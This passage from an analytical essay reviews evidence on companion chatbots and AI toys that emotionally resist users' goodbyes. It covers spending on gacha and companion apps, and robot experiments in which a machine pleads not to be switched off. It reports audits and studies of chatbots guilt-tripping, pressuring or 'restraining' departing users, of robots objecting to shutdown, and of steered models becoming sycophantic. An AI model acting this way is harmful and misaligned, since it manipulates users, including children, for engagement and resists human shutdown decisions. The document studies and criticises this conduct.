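| Ignoring the intent to exit | Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | (none) | 3% |

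The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative farewells, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish produced none in 200 replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

The paper's overall figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An earlier 2025 version of the abstract gave 43%, but the October 2025 version gives 37%, which matches the paper's counts. For an August 2026 talk, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), De Freitas used the phrase "over one-third".

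These averages count small and large apps equally and apply only when someone says goodbye, so they don't measure a typical user's chance of getting such a reply. De Freitas and colleagues searched three other sets of chat records and found farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations, although the share exceeded half in some of the longest. If users of the five apps behaved similarly, they would get a manipulative reply to a farewell in roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations. Heavy users would probably get more, since people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

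Which replies belong in the count is debatable. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest. But the finding does not depend on these premature-exit replies, because excluding them all would still leave about a quarter of the five apps' replies in the count. Only emotional neglect clearly displays a need, and it appeared in about 8% of the five apps' replies. The other tactics work mainly through curiosity, pressure or awkwardness. The audit therefore found a lot of resistance to leaving but less simulated need.

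The differences between apps only loosely match the companies' incentives. An app that carries advertisements can earn from every extra minute of use. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the two highest rates, both carry them, but so does Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish was the only app that sold no premium add-ons, and De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as support for the idea that design intent matters. That record shows that a companion can let people leave politely. But Flourish also differs from the others in its purpose, its characters and probably its model, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of the business model.

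Because the pleas came after only four exchanges, De Freitas and colleagues conclude that they are part of the apps' default behaviour and do not depend on a long relationship. That seems right, but it also means that the audit measured how apps treat near-strangers. GPT-4o played the users, so the audit could not measure how people react, which the same team studied in separate experiments.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

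Language models have also brought pleading back to physical toys. Companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross et al., 2025), tested four toys with built-in chatbots: the Kumma teddy bear, Robot MINI, Miko 3 and Curio's Grok (not xAI's chatbot of the same name). When testers said they needed to go, two of the four toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

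These toys sometimes objected to a goodbye and sometimes did not, whereas a Tamagotchi with empty hearts behaves the same way every time. Such inconsistency is typical of language models, and Murray and colleagues note that AI toys largely run on the same technology as chatbots for adults. The result is a count of toys that objected, so it doesn't show how often a child would hear an objection.

Common Sense Media also tested Miko 3, along with a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu and another Curio toy, Grem. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, said the toys had those tendencies and complained that nobody had tested them on children in a realistic way. Curio replied that it designs its products around "parent permission and control". Steyer's charge covers more than toys protesting when a child says goodbye, and it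 adds no evidence about how common those protests are. Curio's answer is only partly reassuring, because a parent who limits playtime still has to deal with a child whose toy has just objected to stopping.

It is also unclear how a toymaker that earns money only from the original sale would profit from these protests, since longer conversations add to the cost of running the model. The protests may help sell the toy by making it seem livelier, or they may be an unintended side effect.

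### Where a plea comes from

Rauh and colleagues tried to separate what designers had built into the apps from what the models had generated. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in the models' output, and 20 were unclear. Interface features are stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a generated plea, which the model may have picked up in training without anyone at the company choosing it. Someone drew the tear in *Todo Math*, and someone put Replika's character behind the subscription offer, though neither may have meant to exploit anyone.

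On many apps, another user, rather than the company, may have written the character. Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters, and PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters. On these two apps and Talkie, De Freitas and colleagues chose at random from the popular characters shown on the screen. If a user had written one of them as a jealous lover, a reply in which he grabs the departing visitor by the arm would be faithful role-play. Some people seek out this kind of role-play, and Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, whose affection is possessive and sometimes violent. Even when a user wrote the character, the company still chooses which characters to promote and can profit when the conversation continues.

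Replika is more informative because the researchers created a new profile for each of its 200 conversations, so no other user had written the character. Its rate of 31% reflects a combination of the company's instructions and the model's default behavior. Separating the two would require running the same model with and without the instructions, which an outsider can't easily do. Internal documents would be better evidence of what the company intended, particularly if they showed that staff had compared different farewells and chosen the one that kept users in the conversation longest.

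The source of a plea also affects how a company can remove it. A designer can delete a tear from a sign-up screen in an afternoon. A company can stop promoting characters that refuse to let people leave, though some users would miss them. Removing a plea that a model has learned is harder, because the model can produce it again in different words.

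## Spending records and surveys from games and companion apps

Audits show how a character reacts when a user tries to leave or declines to buy, but they can't show whether those reactions increase spending. Sales records show what people bought, but rarely why. Surveys record how players feel about a character, but most rely on what players remember spending or expect to spend.

### From devices to random eggs

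Buyers of Bandai's original Tamagotchi paid once and then fed the creature for free. Neopets, a website that opened in 1999, gave the pet away. The pets got hungry but never died, and players could feed them without paying, using points they earned on the site. The company made money from merchandise and advertising, including games built around sponsors' products. In 2007 it also began selling a second currency for real money, and players spent that currency mostly on clothes and backgrounds for their pets.

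Adopt Me!, a game on the Roblox platform, added pets in 2019. Players hatch them from eggs, most of which contain a random animal of varying rarity. Players earn the game's money partly by feeding, washing and resting the pets they already have, and they can also buy it with Robux, the platform's paid currency. A child who wants a rarer animal can therefore either do more of these chores or pay to skip them.

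Children buy random eggs because they want a pet they do not yet own. Attachment to their current pet may not help these sales and could even hurt them, since most of the children in Turkle's Furby study refused a replacement for a broken toy. Sales of clothes or food for an existing pet are better evidence that attachment brings in money.

The random draw also came from the toy business. *Addiction and Spending in Gacha Games* (Lakić, Bernik and Čep, 2023) traces the word "gacha" to Gachapon, Bandai's name for toys sold in capsules from vending machines. A turn of the handle costs 200 to 300 yen. Mobile games adopted the idea around 2010 and replaced the plastic toy with a character or card.

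### What a gacha draw costs

In Genshin Impact, each draw has a 0.6% chance of producing a five-star character, the rarest kind, and the 90th draw is guaranteed to produce one if the previous 89 have not. *Inherent Addiction Mechanisms in Video Games' Gacha* (Thavamuni, Khalid and Iida, 2025) puts the price at about $2 a draw. Each draw takes 160 gems, which cost 1.2 cents each in the largest bundle and 1.6 cents in the smallest. Players also earn gems slowly by playing.

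To find the average number of draws, note that a player makes the first draw for certain, the second only if the first failed (a 99.4% chance), the third only if the first two failed, and so on up to the 90th:

*average draws = 1 + 0.994 + 0.994² + … + 0.994⁸⁹ = (1 − 0.994⁹⁰) ÷ 0.006 ≈ 70*

The chance of failing 89 times in a row is 0.994⁸⁹, or about 59%, so under these rules most players would reach the guarantee, and those without free gems would pay the full $180.

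The real game has slightly better odds. Its published five-star rate, including the guarantee, is 1.6%, or an average of one in every 62.5 draws. A flat 0.6% chance with a guarantee at draw 90 would give only 1.4%, so the odds must rise before then. Players who pooled their records found that the rise starts at about draw 74. Around 64% of players reach that point without a five-star character, but most of them get one within the next few draws, and few need the 90th.

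A second rule makes a particular character more expensive. The first five-star character a player draws has had roughly an even chance of being the one on offer, and if it isn't, the next five-star is guaranteed to be. A change in 2024 improved the odds slightly. On average, a player therefore has to draw about one and a half five-star characters to get the one they want.

| Rule | Average draws | Average cost | Most a player can need |
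|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% chance, no guarantee | 167 | $333 | No limit |
| 0.6% chance, guarantee at draw 90 | 70 | $139 | 90 draws ($180) |
| Odds that also rise before draw 90 | 62.5 | $125 | 90 draws ($180) |
| One particular character, at even odds | 94 | $188 | 180 draws ($360) |

Thavamuni and colleagues give $333 as the average cost of a five-star character, but that figure leaves out the guarantee. They also write that a guarantee increases the average number of draws. With the same base odds, a guarantee lowers that average because it limits how many draws in a row can fail.

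A guarantee can still encourage spending in another way. Suppose a character is worth $100 to a player. Under the simple rule in the table's second row, the expected cost is $139, so the player should not start buying draws. But if they use free gems for 50 draws and fail each time, they need only another 36 draws on average, which cost about $71. Paying now makes sense because the expected remaining cost is below $100, even though the player likes the character no more than before.

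Companies added guarantees after players complained about extreme losses. Lakić and colleagues report that in 2016 one player of the Japanese game Granblue Fantasy spent 700,000 yen to obtain a limited-time character. After an outcry, the developer, Cygames, let players exchange 300 failed draws for a character of their choice. Such a rule caps the price of one character but not a player's total spending, since the company can release another character a few weeks later.

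### Surveys of attachment and intention to buy

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,045 Chinese players for *Getting hooked on mobile games*, the largest of the surveys on attachment and spending. They measured parasocial interaction, the feeling of dealing with a character as though it were a person, and combined it with the investment model, which was first used to explain why couples stay together. In this model, people stay committed when they are satisfied, have already put a lot into the relationship and see no good alternative.

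Players who reported more parasocial interaction were more satisfied with the game and more committed to it, had invested more in it, and saw fewer good alternatives. Satisfaction and investment were in turn positively related to intention to buy. The finding about alternatives fits the idea that attachment makes rival products poor substitutes, which would let a company charge more. But players who have already invested a lot may simply like spending on games and expect to continue.

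The type of bond may also matter for spending. Gong and Huang (2023), in *Finding love in online games*, surveyed 615 Chinese women who played otome games (romance games aimed at women). Ordinary and romantic parasocial interaction were both associated with an intention to keep playing, and romantic interaction was also directly related to an intention to buy. A player who likes the characters but has no romantic attachment to them may therefore keep playing without intending to buy anything.

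*I Like, I Attach, I Spend* reports a smaller survey of 207 Indonesian players of Zenless Zone Zero, another miHoYo game. Players who reported liking a character more also reported stronger attachment and a stronger intention to buy. The proposed path to that intention through parasocial interaction and commitment to the game was not statistically significant. The difference from the Chinese results could be due to the game, the sample or the way each team measured closeness.

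None of these three surveys measured what players went on to buy. Players can say they intend to buy without spending anything, and a fan may see saying so as a way to express affection for the character. Even a player who sincerely intends to buy may not do so after getting lucky on the first free draw.

### Surveys that asked about spending

*Exploring Emotional Investment* (Limanseto, 2025) surveyed 437 otome players, focusing on the romance game Love and Deepspace. Parasocial interaction was linked to spending when considered alone, but the link weakened when the analysis included emotional engagement and fear of missing out. In that analysis, fear of missing out during limited-time events was the strongest predictor of spending, and enjoyment did not significantly predict it.

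The effects of scarcity and attachment are hard to separate, even though this result appears to favor scarcity. A player who doesn't care about a character has little reason to fear missing that character's event. If attachment causes the fear and the fear causes the purchase, an analysis that holds fear constant removes part of the effect of attachment. But some players may spend heavily without a strong bond to any character if they worry about missing any event. A single survey can't distinguish these players from those whose fear comes from attachment.

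Limanseto also found that both graphics and voice acting strengthened parasocial interaction, but only voice acting had an indirect effect on spending through it. Voice acting may therefore be commercially useful, although she measured a "spending tendency" that players reported in a questionnaire and did not check it against receipts.

The clearest evidence against a simple link between attachment and spending comes from Mystic Messenger, a free otome game in which the player exchanges messages with a group of characters over eleven days. Chat rooms open every two or three hours, and a player who misses one can use in-app currency to recover it. For *Yearning for Love*, a 2025 conference paper, Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi surveyed 402 women who had played in the previous six months, asking how strongly each woman loved her favourite character, whether she had ever paid, and how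 much.

Among 402 people, love for the character was almost unrelated to having paid (r = 0.064, p = 0.20). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square shows that the two measures share about 0.4% of their variation. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.16, so there may be a small positive link, but not a strong one, at least among players like these.

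The results were different for the amount spent. Women who had spent $150 or more scored 0.71 points higher on the seven-point love scale than those who had spent between $5 and $50, and 0.59 points higher than those who had spent between $50 and $150. These differences are moderate, roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. They are also based on few people, because only 12% of the women, about 48 players, had spent more than $100.

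Women who felt less romantically lonely were slightly more likely to have paid (r = −0.133, p = 0.007), although Buhleier and colleagues had expected lonely players to pay more. Romantic loneliness was practically unrelated to love for a character (r = −0.048). Most of the women, 62%, were in a relationship, and the researchers suggest as one possible explanation that players with partners pay to save time because they can't keep checking their phones for the next chat. Among those who paid, however, women who had spent $50 to $150 were lonelier than those who had spent less than $5.

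The sample helps explain the weak correlation with love. Buhleier and colleagues recruited from fan communities, and the average score for love was about 5.2 out of 7. Because nearly all the respondents loved the characters, the survey can reveal little about how they differ from players who never cared and deleted the game. Devoted players could also often earn the currency instead of buying it, so love might lead to hours of play without any payment.

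Attachment can also lead to spending that doesn't go to the game company. Buhleier and colleagues mention a Chinese woman who spent more than $39,000 on an illuminated advertisement for a character in the romance game Mr Love: Queen's Choice. She presumably bought it out of affection for the character.

### Random draws and problem gambling

A player may also overspend because of the random draw itself. Gacha is a type of loot box, and many loot boxes contain weapons or clothing unrelated to a character the player loves.

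Lakić and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by David Zendle and Paul Cairns, who compared spending on loot boxes with scores on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems. To hide their purpose, Zendle and Cairns asked about several kinds of game purchases. Average spending in the previous month rose with the risk of problem gambling:

| Gambling group | Average monthly spending on loot boxes |
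|---|---|
| No gambling problem | $11.14 |
| Low risk | $21.87 |
| Moderate risk | $27.55 |
| Problem gambling | $38.24 |

Problem gamblers spent more than three times as much as people without a gambling problem. Zendle and Cairns could not tell whether loot boxes lead people into gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either possibility should worry a game company, but the remedies differ. Keeping children away from loot boxes might help if the boxes cause gambling problems, while spending limits would matter more if adults already have these problems before they buy loot boxes.

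Two other studies in the same review link loot boxes to problem gambling. Wen Li and Lia Nower found that people who bought loot boxes gambled online more often and had more serious gambling problems than those who did not. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark found that risky use of loot boxes was associated with problem gambling and mistaken beliefs about luck. The relationship was weaker in their second sample, perhaps because only 15.5% of its participants were current gamblers, compared with 53.2% in the first.

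*Effects of Mobile Gacha Games on Gambling Behavior and Psychological Health* (Han, 2025) surveyed members of South Korean gacha communities. Players who spent more, or played more often or for longer, scored higher on a modified version of the same gambling questionnaire. The age at which they had started mattered little. The modified questionnaire asks about losing control of gacha spending, so it partly measures spending itself. This makes Han's result weaker evidence of a link with ordinary gambling than Zendle and Cairns's result.

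*Betting on Connection*, a preprint, examines whether gambling-like play is connected to attachment, using 584 players recruited from Reddit forums about gacha games, 82% of them men. The researchers asked whether each player had a parasocial relationship with a character, then tested whether risky spending on draws was linked to depression through problem gaming. The preprint reports this link only for players with such a relationship. For the others, it was absent or negative.

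A bond with a character may make random draws more harmful, because it gives the player more reason to keep drawing and playing. Alternatively, people who are already depressed may be more likely both to retreat into a game and to grow close to a character in it. All the measures came from one survey, so the order of events is unknown. The outcome measured was depression, which can occur without higher spending.

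### What Talkie and Xingye earn

Company accounts do not depend on people remembering what they spent. MiniMax's draft prospectus gives figures for Talkie and Xingye that exclude the company's video generator and other tools.

| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Users who paid at least once | 119,700 | 585,500 | 1,390,400 |
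| Subscription revenue | $0.6 million | $4.0 million | $6.6 million |
| Purchases of in-app credit | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
| Advertising revenue | None | $14.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Total revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Average spending per payer | $6 | $8 | $5 |

The average payer spent about $5 in nine months, or roughly 60 cents a month. Many payers probably bought something small or subscribed briefly, which suggests that the typical customer was not paying every month to keep a companion. The figure understates what some people paid, because MiniMax spreads a subscription fee across the period it covers. Only part of an annual subscription bought in September would appear in these accounts.

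The share of users who pay is also small. The apps had 51 million new users in the nine months, so the 1.39 million payers were at most 2.7% of all users. MiniMax counts devices and accounts, so one person may appear more than once. In the Mystic Messenger survey, 70% of the women had paid, but they were devoted fans and don't represent everyone who tries a companion app.

These accounts also cast doubt on a claim from inside the business. In 2024 a Talkie product manager told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose article KrASIA published in English, that the "paid conversion rate" was 80% among users who engaged with the app for a week. If 80% of those users went on to pay, the 585,500 payers that year would mean that only about 730,000 people used the app for a week, although Talkie and Xingye averaged 14.7 million users a month. The manager may have been describing a narrower group or meant something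 else by "paid conversion".

Talkie's random draws for companion cards do not seem to be a large source of revenue either. Purchases of in-app credit made up about 5% of what Talkie and Xingye earned in the first nine months of 2025. Unless subscribers receive many draws as part of their fee, the draws can't account for more than that. By contrast, Genshin Impact, a gacha game with the same mechanism, had taken more than $4 billion by 2023, according to Thavamuni and colleagues.

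Compared with the same months of 2024, the number of payers almost tripled, while spending per payer fell from $7 to $5. Growth therefore came from more people paying small amounts. Long-standing users may still have been paying more each year as they grew attached, because many new customers spending little would lower the average. To see whether people pay more as a bond deepens, MiniMax would need to follow the same users over time.

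Advertising revenue is an even weaker measure of attachment, because it can change for reasons unrelated to how people feel about their companions. It grew by 13% over the same period while the average number of monthly users grew by 62%, so revenue per user fell by about 30%. Users may have seen fewer advertisements, or more of them may have lived in countries where advertisers pay less.

MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, earned $17.5 million in those nine months from 311,100 payers. That is about $56 each, more than ten times the figure for Talkie and Xingye, so people will evidently pay for AI products without any simulated affection. Hailuo's higher figure also makes company-wide averages a misleading guide to spending on companion apps. Across all MiniMax's consumer products, the average payer spent $15, three times as much as a Talkie or Xingye payer.

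MiniMax's more recent accounts combine all these products. Its revenue in 2025 was $79 million, including $53.1 million from consumer products, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it earned $116.6 million. Consumer products brought in $42.6 million of that, twice as much as a year earlier. The company attributed the increase partly to users' greater willingness to pay and named Hailuo AI among the products behind it. It did not report separate revenue or numbers of paying users for Talkie and Xingye, so it is unclear whether the companion business grew.

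MiniMax has made little profit from selling companionship so far. In the first nine months of 2025, its consumer products as a group made a gross profit of $1.8 million on revenue of $38 million, a margin of under 5%, before research and marketing costs. Scripted romances can do business on a similar scale without a language model. Buhleier and colleagues cite annual earnings of 5,392 million yen (about $37 million at their exchange rate) for Voltage, a Japanese developer with more than 100 dating games.

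### Heavy payers

Averages hide the people whom exploitation would affect most. The games industry calls its biggest spenders "whales", and Lakić and colleagues describe gacha as the best way to hunt them.

The Mystic Messenger survey gives a rough idea of how concentrated spending can be. Of every 100 women, about 30 had paid nothing, 10 less than $5, 48 between $5 and $100, and 12 more than $100. Buhleier and colleagues do not report the average for the group of 48, but if it was $30, the top 12 supplied at least 45% of the money, even if each paid barely more than $100. If the top 12 averaged $250, their share was about two-thirds.

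Spending on Talkie could be similarly uneven. If 1% of its payers, about 13,900 people, had each spent $250 in nine months, they would have supplied 46% of the revenue from subscriptions and credit. The other payers would have spent an average of $3 each, and the overall average would still be $5. The average would be the same if all payers had spent similar small amounts. The two cases have very different implications for users, and telling them apart would require figures for spending at each level.

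Thavamuni and colleagues cite news reports of an extreme case, a teenager who spent more than $20,000 on Genshin Impact in six weeks. At $2 a draw, that would buy 10,000 draws, enough to obtain a chosen character 55 times even with the worst possible luck. Love for one character probably doesn't explain the whole bill. The teenager may have wanted a full collection, stronger versions of the same characters, or the excitement of the draw.

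Some heavy spenders are probably rich fans who don't regret what they spend. But in the loot-box studies, average spending rises with gambling problems, which suggests that others struggle to control their spending.

### Whether attachment causes the spending

The survey findings are consistent with attachment leading some people to spend more, particularly the biggest spenders, but also with spending deepening attachment. A Mystic Messenger player who pays for extra scenes, calls and stories spends more time with the character and learns more about him. The extra content her $150 bought may be part of why she loves him, and she may also value him more because she paid so much.

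Income and enthusiasm could make attachment and spending rise together without either causing the other. Someone with free evenings and money to spare can play for longer, grow fonder of the characters and buy more. Researchers can adjust survey results for income or hours played, but attachment may itself lead people to play longer, so adjusting for hours can remove some of attachment's effect on spending.

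Other problems make a real effect look smaller. Fan surveys leave out people who never formed a bond, and random draws make spending depend partly on luck. Under the simple gacha rule, about one player in four gets the character within 50 draws, while most need all 90, so two equally attached players can spend very different amounts. A correlation near zero, such as the one for having paid in Mystic Messenger, does not prove that attachment has no commercial value.

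This evidence makes it likely that attachment contributes to some purchases in romance games, but it does not show how much. The evidence for companion apps is weaker. MiniMax's accounts show that a company can attract 20 million monthly users to AI characters and persuade some to pay, but they do not measure attachment. People might subscribe because they love a character or because they want faster replies.

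These surveys also don't separate the effect of simulated need from that of attachment, because none compared players whose character begged or sulked with players whose character did not. A woman may buy a new chapter out of attachment, because she loves the hero and wants to know what happens to him, and be delighted with it. To show exploitation, researchers would need evidence that she bought something she would have refused on reflection.

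A company could find much of this evidence in its own records. It could randomly show half of the subscribers who try to cancel a pleading message and the other half a plain confirmation, then compare renewals, refund requests and cancellations over the next few months. If the pleading message raised renewals but many of the extra subscribers soon asked for refunds, luck, income and prior enthusiasm could not easily explain the difference.

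## Controlled experiments on simulated distress and attachment

Outside researchers can't randomise what a company shows its paying subscribers, but they can build their own character, pay volunteers to spend time with it and vary what it does when the volunteers leave. These experiments can show whether a plea to stay changes what people do. So far they have mostly measured feelings, stated intentions and time spent with the character, often in people who had met it only minutes earlier.

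### Six replies to a goodbye

After auditing six apps, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults in May 2025. Each earned $3 for a 15-minute chat with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to resemble the popular apps. A message then told participants to send one of three prepared goodbyes. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned farewell, which was either neutral or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit. Participants could end the chat immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for the extra time but did not announce it in advance, so it gave participants no reason to stay.

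| Jessie's reply | Seconds after the goodbye | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
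| Plea of need ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to messages sent after the curiosity hook. Time in the chat rose about sixfold.

The last row is the most important for an account of simulated need. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" had the smallest effect of the five tactics on every measure. It kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, whereas the curiosity hook added 82 seconds. The difference between the plea and the premature-exit reply is too small to be meaningful. Among people who saw the plea, the standard deviation of the times was 91 seconds, more than twice the average, so a minority who kept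 talking probably account for much of the increase.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They tested whether each of these could statistically explain the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with participants sending a short retort. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

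The guilt result is evidence against the idea that the plea works by making people feel responsible for the character, at least during a first conversation. It doesn't rule the idea out, because participants rated their feelings after the chat, and the researchers had doubted from the start that 15 minutes would create enough closeness for guilt to matter.

The questionnaire also left out politeness, which was common in what people wrote. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants answered Jessie's manipulative farewell. Of the replies to the plea of need, 54% were polite, 21% were negative and 2% showed curiosity. One participant reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across all five tactics, three-quarters of those who answered repeated that they were leaving. Someone who stays to soften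 a goodbye is still responding to a display of need, even if they feel no guilt, and the experiment can't show how much of the extra time came from politeness.

The comparison with the neutral farewell is also limited because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the other replies invite an answer. No group saw an ordinary friendly question, such as what the user was doing that evening, so any reply that seems to expect a response might produce some of the effect. Participants also said goodbye because the screen told them to, and people with a real reason to leave, such as collecting a child from school, may be harder to delay.

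### Whether strangers can stand in for attached users

These participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The experiment is a fair test of how apps treat new users, since the audit found pleas after only four exchanges. It also shows that a manipulative farewell can delay people who have no bond with the character. But exploiting attachment requires a bond, and the effect on attached users could be larger or smaller.

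The effect could be larger among attached users because they have more to lose, as De Freitas predicts. Many of them also chose a companion for its affection, and may mind a character that seems needy less than the general public would. But a user who has read the same plea every night for a year may ignore it. The 26 seconds can't be adjusted to account for these differences.

In June 2025, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,160 people to match the US population and had them chat with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. Half then saw the neutral farewell and half saw the curiosity hook. The hook again led people to stay longer and write more messages and words, and it worked equally well after the short and the long chat.

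This shows that the hook can work through curiosity even when people have almost no relationship with the companion. The experiment provides little evidence about need, because it didn't include the plea and ten more minutes with a stranger doesn't amount to attachment. In an April 2026 summary of the work, the team reports that the hook had a weaker effect through curiosity when people perceived an intent to manipulate them.

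A better test would use people who already have a companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited current users of AI companions, who talked to a generic "Study Bot" once a week for a month and rated it after each chat so that the researchers could compare it with the users' own companions. A similar study that randomly varied the bot's farewells would show whether a plea from a new bot affects these users as it affects other people. Testing a plea from their own companion would require help from the company that runs it.

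### What an unwelcome plea might cost the company

A plea that keeps someone in a chat for half a minute may also make them want to quit the app. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 US adults to imagine using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. Each participant read one exchange in which the user said goodbye and the character gave one of the six replies, then answered questions on 100-point scales.

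| Reply | Would stop using the app | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 45.6 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 63.8 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 65.8 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 60.7 | 20.5 |
| Plea of need | 70.0 | 75.7 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 76.0 | 37.4 |

The plea of need and the restraint did the most damage. Both clearly raised all three scores and made people more inclined to criticize the app to others. The curiosity hook did not reliably raise any of the scores, although readers found it more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

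Some participants in the first experiment had already reacted this way without being asked. One posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive".

These ratings can't be converted into a cancellation rate. Readers rated their intent to quit at 45.6 out of 100 even after a neutral goodbye, probably because they had no reason to want an imaginary app. A real subscriber would be giving up a character they know. The answers about liability are also hard to interpret, because many readers who called the company liable did not think it deserved to be sued.

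The two experiments still suggest that pleading is a poor commercial tactic with new users. It gained less than a third as much time as the curiosity hook, and only the plea made readers want to leave the app. A company that tested both on newcomers would probably keep the hook and drop the plea. Yet the audit found more pleas of need than curiosity hooks in real apps. Perhaps the plea works better on established users, or companies never chose it through testing and their models picked it up from fiction and role-play.

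### Robots that ask to stay switched on

Psychologists tested pleas from machines before today's companion apps existed. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people played a game with a cat-like robot and were then asked to switch it off, believing this would erase its personality. All of them did, but they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable. The experiment did not compare a robot that objected with one that stayed silent.

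*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared how people responded when a robot did or did not object to being switched off. In a German laboratory, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

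Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off took an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one.

The experiment also varied how friendly the robot was. With some participants it joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept to the task. People liked the friendly version more, but they were not reliably more likely to leave it on, and its plea was not clearly more effective. Among people who switched off a pleading robot, those who had met the friendly version hesitated for 6.2 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for those who had met the businesslike one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from the businesslike robot didn't fit the impression people had formed of it. Hesitation may therefore reflect surprise as much as concern for the robot.

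This is weak evidence against the prediction that a stronger bond makes a plea more effective, because liking a robot after ten minutes is very different from being attached to it, and each of the four groups had only about 21 people.

People also had mixed reasons for leaving Nao on. Some felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others said they had been given a free choice, wanted to see what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

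In a later experiment, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) removed the free choice by telling 106 students in Hungary at the start that they had to turn Nao off when they finished. When the students reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five of them (33%) did not turn it off, though this figure seems to include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The share did not depend on whether the student had worked as the robot's equal, supervised it or only talked to it. Students who felt more tension after the request were more likely to go along with it.

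The similar shares in the two experiments, 30% and 33%, do not establish a successful replication, because every robot in the Hungarian study pleaded. Without a silent robot for comparison, nobody can tell how many students would have hesitated anyway. *Crisis Ahead?*, an article on the reliability of human–robot research, points out that replications in the field are still rare and that the first few have run into problems.

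Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm followed their movements as if interested. The students then pressed a button to turn the arm off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, which is how robots usually shut down, and most of these students described the arm as having died. For the others, the arm slowly folded inward first, and most said it had gone to sleep. This group also rated the arm as more likeable. A designer can therefore make leaving a machine feel better or worse without using dialogue, and the gentler shutdown may be more popular.

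None of these students paid anything to leave the robot on. Leaving it on meant at most an awkward moment with the experimenter, but about two-thirds still switched it off.

### A month with a warmer or more reserved model

Researchers have to follow people for longer to learn how attachment develops. In the most detailed trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship and had people talk to it for four weeks.

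An ordinary way to make a chatbot warmer is to write the instruction into its prompt, but a user can often talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, using nearly 16,000 pairs of warm and reserved responses. Adding the vector to the activations makes warm responses more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved ones more likely:

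*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The multiplier λ sets how strongly a model is steered. The trial used five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. When simulated users demanded a different style, a steered model's warmth score changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on prompts changed by about four points.

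Warm responses contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the relationship. The vector also made the model agree with and flatter the user more. In tests, this sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Sycophancy may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of warmth.

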